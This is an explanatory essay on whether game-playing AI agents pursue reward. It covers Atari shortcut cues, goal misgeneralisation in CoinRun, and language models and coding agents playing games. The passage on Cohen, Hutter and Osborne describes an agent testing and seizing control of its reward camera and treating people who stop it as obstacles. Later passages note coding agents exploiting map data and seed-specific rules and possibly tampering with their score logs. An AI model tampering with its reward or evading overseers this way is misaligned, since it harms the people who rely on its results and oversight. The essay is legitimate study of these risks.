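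Turner's argument fits PPO best, since PPO directly raises the probability of actions that turned out well. It is weaker for an agent like MuZero, which is designed to choose moves using predicted reward. Another reply is that if training is so varied that every stand-in for reward sometimes fails, a policy that models the reward itself will score best, and selection will favour pursuing reward. But the agent has to encounter those failures in training, and it might still learn a set of cues that together work well enough.

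Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a more alarming conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees, and the agent's experience fits both hypotheses equally well. To test them, the agent can hold paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the agent has learned that it can get more reward by controlling the camera's view than by improving the world.

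A small calculation shows why such an agent would run the test. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a covered camera would earn 1 if the camera hypothesis is true, and 1,000 steps remain. The test takes one step and costs at most 0.6. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 20%, the expected gain is

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.6) \times 999 \approx 80$$

The test would be worth its cost even at a probability of 0.2%.

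Cohen and colleagues rely on several assumptions to reach this conclusion. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and plan rationally under uncertainty. It must lack a strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers had in mind. It must lose little by experimenting, and it must have actions that can affect how the reward arrives. They argue that if an advanced agent secured its reward, it would keep using resources to protect that reward, and that people who tried to stop it would be obstacles.

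Turner and Cohen's group mostly describe different kinds of agent. Cohen's group describes a planner that tries to work out what determines its reward and acts on its conclusion, while Turner describes a network shaped by past rewards that may never try to work this out. They disagree about which description will fit very capable systems, and Atari offers little evidence on that question.

### What an Atari agent can't test

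An Atari agent normally has 18 joystick actions and can change the score only by playing. The Q\*bert bug comes closest to an exception, but even there the agent got its points by hopping on cubes. The robot that Javed and colleagues built gets its reward through a camera, so it looks more like the example with the box, but its motors only move a joystick. To repeat the test with the paper, it would need an arm that could hold a printed reward marker in front of the camera.

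An experimenter could give an ordinary agent such as DQN a nineteenth action that adds 1,000 points to the score in memory. DQN explores at random, so it would soon try the action and then use it constantly. That result would tell us little, because both Turner and Cohen's group would expect an agent to repeat an action that training has rewarded thousands of times. They disagree about what an agent would do if it had never used the action but had evidence of what it does. DQN can't be used to test this, because it can learn about an action only by seeing what follows it.

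In a more modest test, researchers can take two explanations of a policy that predict the same play in the original Atari game and change the game so that their predictions differ.

### Following the paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down towards the ball's height, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, who built the SCoBots agents, found in 2024 that both pixel-based and object-centric agents used the opponent's position to return the ball. The agents' scores fell when the researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour.

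Importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that most affect a decision, had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have thought the agent was responding to all three, as it should.

The same Darmstadt group describes a cleaner test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In the LazyEnemy version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball is flying towards the agent. The software reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect when this is happening, and keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The ball obeys the same rules as before, so a person can still play by watching it, but an agent that relies on the opponent's movement loses that guide when it needs to return the ball.

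Training on the score could not have prevented this, because following the ball and following the paddle earned the same points in every training game.

### Easier games, lower scores

Researchers had tested agents on altered Atari games before. Many cartridges came with several game modes and difficulty settings, which ALE makes available. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN on the default versions of a few games and found that it performed poorly on other versions. Standard techniques for reducing overfitting (learning details that hold only in the training data) helped somewhat.

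Many of those other versions were harder than the default, so a lower score could just reflect a harder game. The Darmstadt group therefore looked for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, it stopped the traffic in Freeway, lined up the ice blocks in Frostbite and kept them still, and removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. In Space Invaders, it moved the shields one or three pixels to the right, a change players often don't notice.

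The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. The group tested them on 17 games with one to four variations each, and measured performance after subtracting the random-play score. If an agent scores 1,000 points more than random play in the original and 400 more in the variation, its performance has dropped by 60%. Performance dropped significantly for every type of agent across the full set. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at about 20% overall. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a larger network, stayed above the human reference on average.

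To compare the agents with people, the group picked one variation of each of 15 games. Volunteers practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the variation for 15 more. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, and much higher in 11 of those. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more.

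These figures don't measure how often agents fail on easier games in general, because the group chose variations in which most agents did badly and people were likely to do well. The human players could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, which they always played last, while the agents had to rely on what they had learned in the original game. A fairer comparison would give the agents some training time in the changed game, or test people on their first few seconds in it.

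The group concludes that reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand, and explicitly questions the view in *Reward is Enough*. The results are good evidence against treating a human-level score as a sign of human-like understanding. They are weaker evidence against the view of Silver and his co-authors, because their claim was about rich environments, and ordinary Pong never requires an agent to cope with an opponent that stands still.

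### Lost skill or wrong goal?

The Darmstadt group calls its agents misaligned, but an agent may score lower in a changed game either because it can no longer do what it was doing or because it does the same thing just as well but no longer earns points for it. Researchers call the second case *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

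Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a platform game (not an Atari one) in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right end during training, but the researchers moved it elsewhere for the test. The agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

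The agent was still good at avoiding pits and monsters, so "get to the end" describes its behaviour better than "get the coin". When the researchers varied the coin's position in some training levels, the agent missed it less often, because running to the end no longer always brought a reward.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's point that rewarding an agent for one thing can teach it to pursue another. It doesn't show that the network contains a goal in any richer sense, because a strong habit of moving right while avoiding danger would produce the same runs.

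By this standard, most of the changed Atari games show lost skill or leave the matter open:

| Changed game | What the agent does | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Avoids dangers, reaches the end and misses the coin | Wrong goal, pursued with skill |
| Pong, opponent stands still | Returns the ball less well | Lost skill, because a cue has stopped working |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by a few pixels | Any drop comes from a change that affects neither rules nor rewards | Lost skill |
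| Kangaroo, monkeys removed | PPO scored nothing in a similar version | Unclear without a description of its play |

In Pong, the agent probably used the opponent's paddle as a sign of where the ball was, and nothing suggests that being level with the opponent was an end in itself. In Kangaroo, a score of zero is consistent with either a wrong goal or lost skill, so a description of the agent's movements would help distinguish them. Going straight to the places where monkeys used to appear and waiting there would suggest a wrong goal, while wandering aimlessly would suggest lost skill.

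### Telling a language model what to aim for

Researchers instead describe the game and its objective to a language model in a prompt, and the game's rewards don't change the model's weights. In *Atari-GPT* (2024), Waytowich and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o choose joystick actions from images of the screen. The models played much worse than human players and trained agents. *TextAtari* (2025) replaced the images with sentences describing object positions, the current score and any reward.

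*AtariBench*, a more recent and detailed study, gave models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ten 30-second runs at each game. The best models beat random play, but trained agents came first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available.

Misunderstanding the goal explains very little of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, examined 300 decisions by three of the models and found 106 failures:

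| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Motion, or where an object is heading | 41 |
| Decision and control | 27 |
| Positions of objects | 19 |
| Seeing or identifying objects | 15 |
| Exploration | 3 |
| Task and rules | 1 |

In one Breakout example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the ball was moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and moved the paddle right five times. It was trying to hit the ball but misjudged the ball's direction. The same problem appeared in multiple-choice questions that stated the immediate aim, such as which way to move a fishing line to catch a particular fish. Accuracy on these decisions ranged from 48% to 94% across models, so some models failed even when they didn't have to work out what to aim for.

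The judge can make mistakes too, and it reviewed only five decisions from one run per model and game. It also relied partly on the models' written reasons, which may not be what caused their actions.

Some failures that look deliberate are accidental. With the whole history of the game in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of its Breakout runs. With a shorter, selected history, the figure was 0.7%. Refusing to serve in Tennis lets an agent avoid losing points, but in Breakout losing a ball doesn't reduce the score, and idling wastes part of the 30-second limit. The model also started serving again more reliably when it received a text notice that it had lost a life, so it had apparently failed to notice that the ball was gone.

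An instruction can also change how a model describes its own aim. For the shooting game Phoenix, the benchmark's developers added a sentence saying that avoiding bombs was the top priority. They then sorted 100 written explanations from each model and prompt by whether they focused on points or on survival:

| Model | Prompt | Focused on points | Focused on survival | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
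| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 76 | 19 | 177.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Survival first | 68 | 25 | 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary | 59 | 34 | 239.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Survival first | 80 | 16 | 243.8 |

Flash wrote somewhat more about survival, as intended. Pro wrote much less about it and more about points, although it was instructed to do the opposite. Both models' rewards rose slightly, but the differences may be chance. In a similar set of 30 Phoenix runs, Flash's average had a standard error of 19.5 points, which is larger than either gain. At least for these two models, what they write about their goal is therefore weak evidence of what they play for.

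### When the model writes the player

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, and people can read the code to check more easily whether it pursues the score. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python programs for six Atari games. The model received a list of the objects on screen and the possible actions, but no explanation of the rules or goal. After each episode, it saw what its program had done and the reward it had earned, then wrote a new version.

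One of its early Pong programs moved the paddle to the ball's current height, arrived late and scored −8. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later:

$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + 5 \times \Delta y_{\text{ball}}$$

where $\Delta y_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's vertical movement per step. It also made the paddle react to smaller distances. The new program scored +18.

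The program uses only the positions of the ball and its own paddle, so an opponent that stands still could not mislead it the way one misled the trained agents. It never uses the score either, although the score is among the data it receives. It plays Pong very well without representing points, so it does not pursue the score.

If anything pursues the score here, it is the process that produced the program, in which a model reads the rewards and revises the code. But much of the progress came from selection. In 72% of the Atari episodes, the program scored less than the best one from earlier in the same run, and Ahmed and colleagues kept the best. They report each run's best episode, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

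The tests with changed rules used only Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The three best programs, unchanged, survived to the end of the test under stronger gravity, air resistance and narrower gaps. They failed when gravity was reversed, even after the numbers in their code were adjusted. This was a loss of skill, since a program that flaps to make the bird rise can't keep it in the air when flapping makes it sink.

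In other experiments, people supplied more of the goal. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, also had a language model revise Python programs, which reached 21 points in Pong, 353 in Breakout and 1,200 in Space Invaders. Along with the score, the feedback for Pong included the number of points still needed to win and advice to stop the opponent from scoring. The best Pong program reached 7 points when the model received only rewards from short stretches of play, and 21 when it received the written feedback and the results of full games. Because both were introduced together, the comparison doesn't show how much the wording helped.

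Weng used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 to write a program for Breakout. An early version scored 387 and then got stuck, returning every ball along a path that no longer hit any bricks. Codex looked at a video and a record of the last moves, then added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when no reward has come for a long time. The score rose to 507, and after further changes it reached the maximum of 864.

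Unlike the Pong program, this one keeps track of reward. It counts the steps since the last point, and it changes its aim after 432 points, when the first wall is gone. But it doesn't compare moves by the points they might bring. It uses the score as a cue, much as it uses the position of the ball, so a policy can represent the score without pursuing it.

Weng also ran the method on all 57 standard games, 342 runs in total, with an instruction close to an open-ended objective. Codex had to continue until it had used 20 million frames, even if the score had levelled off or passed a reference value. After about 9.7 million steps, the median human-normalised score was 0.81 for programs that read the screen and 0.59 for those that read the console's memory. Two standard versions of PPO reached about 0.9 after a similar number of steps. These are Weng's own figures, and they leave out the language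 model's computation.

A coding agent has far more ways to affect its results than an agent limited to joystick moves. It can read files, run programs and write the log that records its own scores. Weng's prompt prohibited the agent from reading the game's source code, its tests or any hidden state. In a related project with the shooting game VizDoom, early programs used map data and special rules for particular random seeds, but the final version doesn't. Those shortcuts are still ways of playing the game. But unlike an ordinary Atari agent, a coding agent could at least attempt the interference that Cohen's group describes.

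### Finding the goal in ARC-AGI-3

In Atari, a player can see from the score when something has gone well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of games in which players get no instructions and must work out both how the game works and what its goal is. Each game is displayed on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, plus 110 games the organisers keep private for testing.

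Each level has a completion condition. *Memento 3* (2026) defines it formally as a set of states that complete the level, just like the finish line in a shortest-path problem. The benchmark then compares the number of actions the agent took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 scores 100%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. The maximum score is 115%. Continuing to act in a level only lowers the score, whereas in Atlantis an agent can always score more by playing on. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score, because only actions in the game count.

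The game gives no points along the way, so an agent that repeats whatever last brought points has little to learn from. But a poor result doesn't show that a model failed to find the goal. The model may have understood what to do but been unable to do it, or used up many actions while exploring, and the level score doesn't separate these causes.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tried to separate them by rebuilding five of the public games in text, with short strings in place of the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules, so it could discover goals of this kind. This suggests that much of the originals' difficulty lies in seeing and spatial reasoning. The text versions are only approximate, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, and rebuilding the games may have removed part of what made the goal hard to find. The text versions also didn't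 reproduce people's advantage of needing fewer actions than models.
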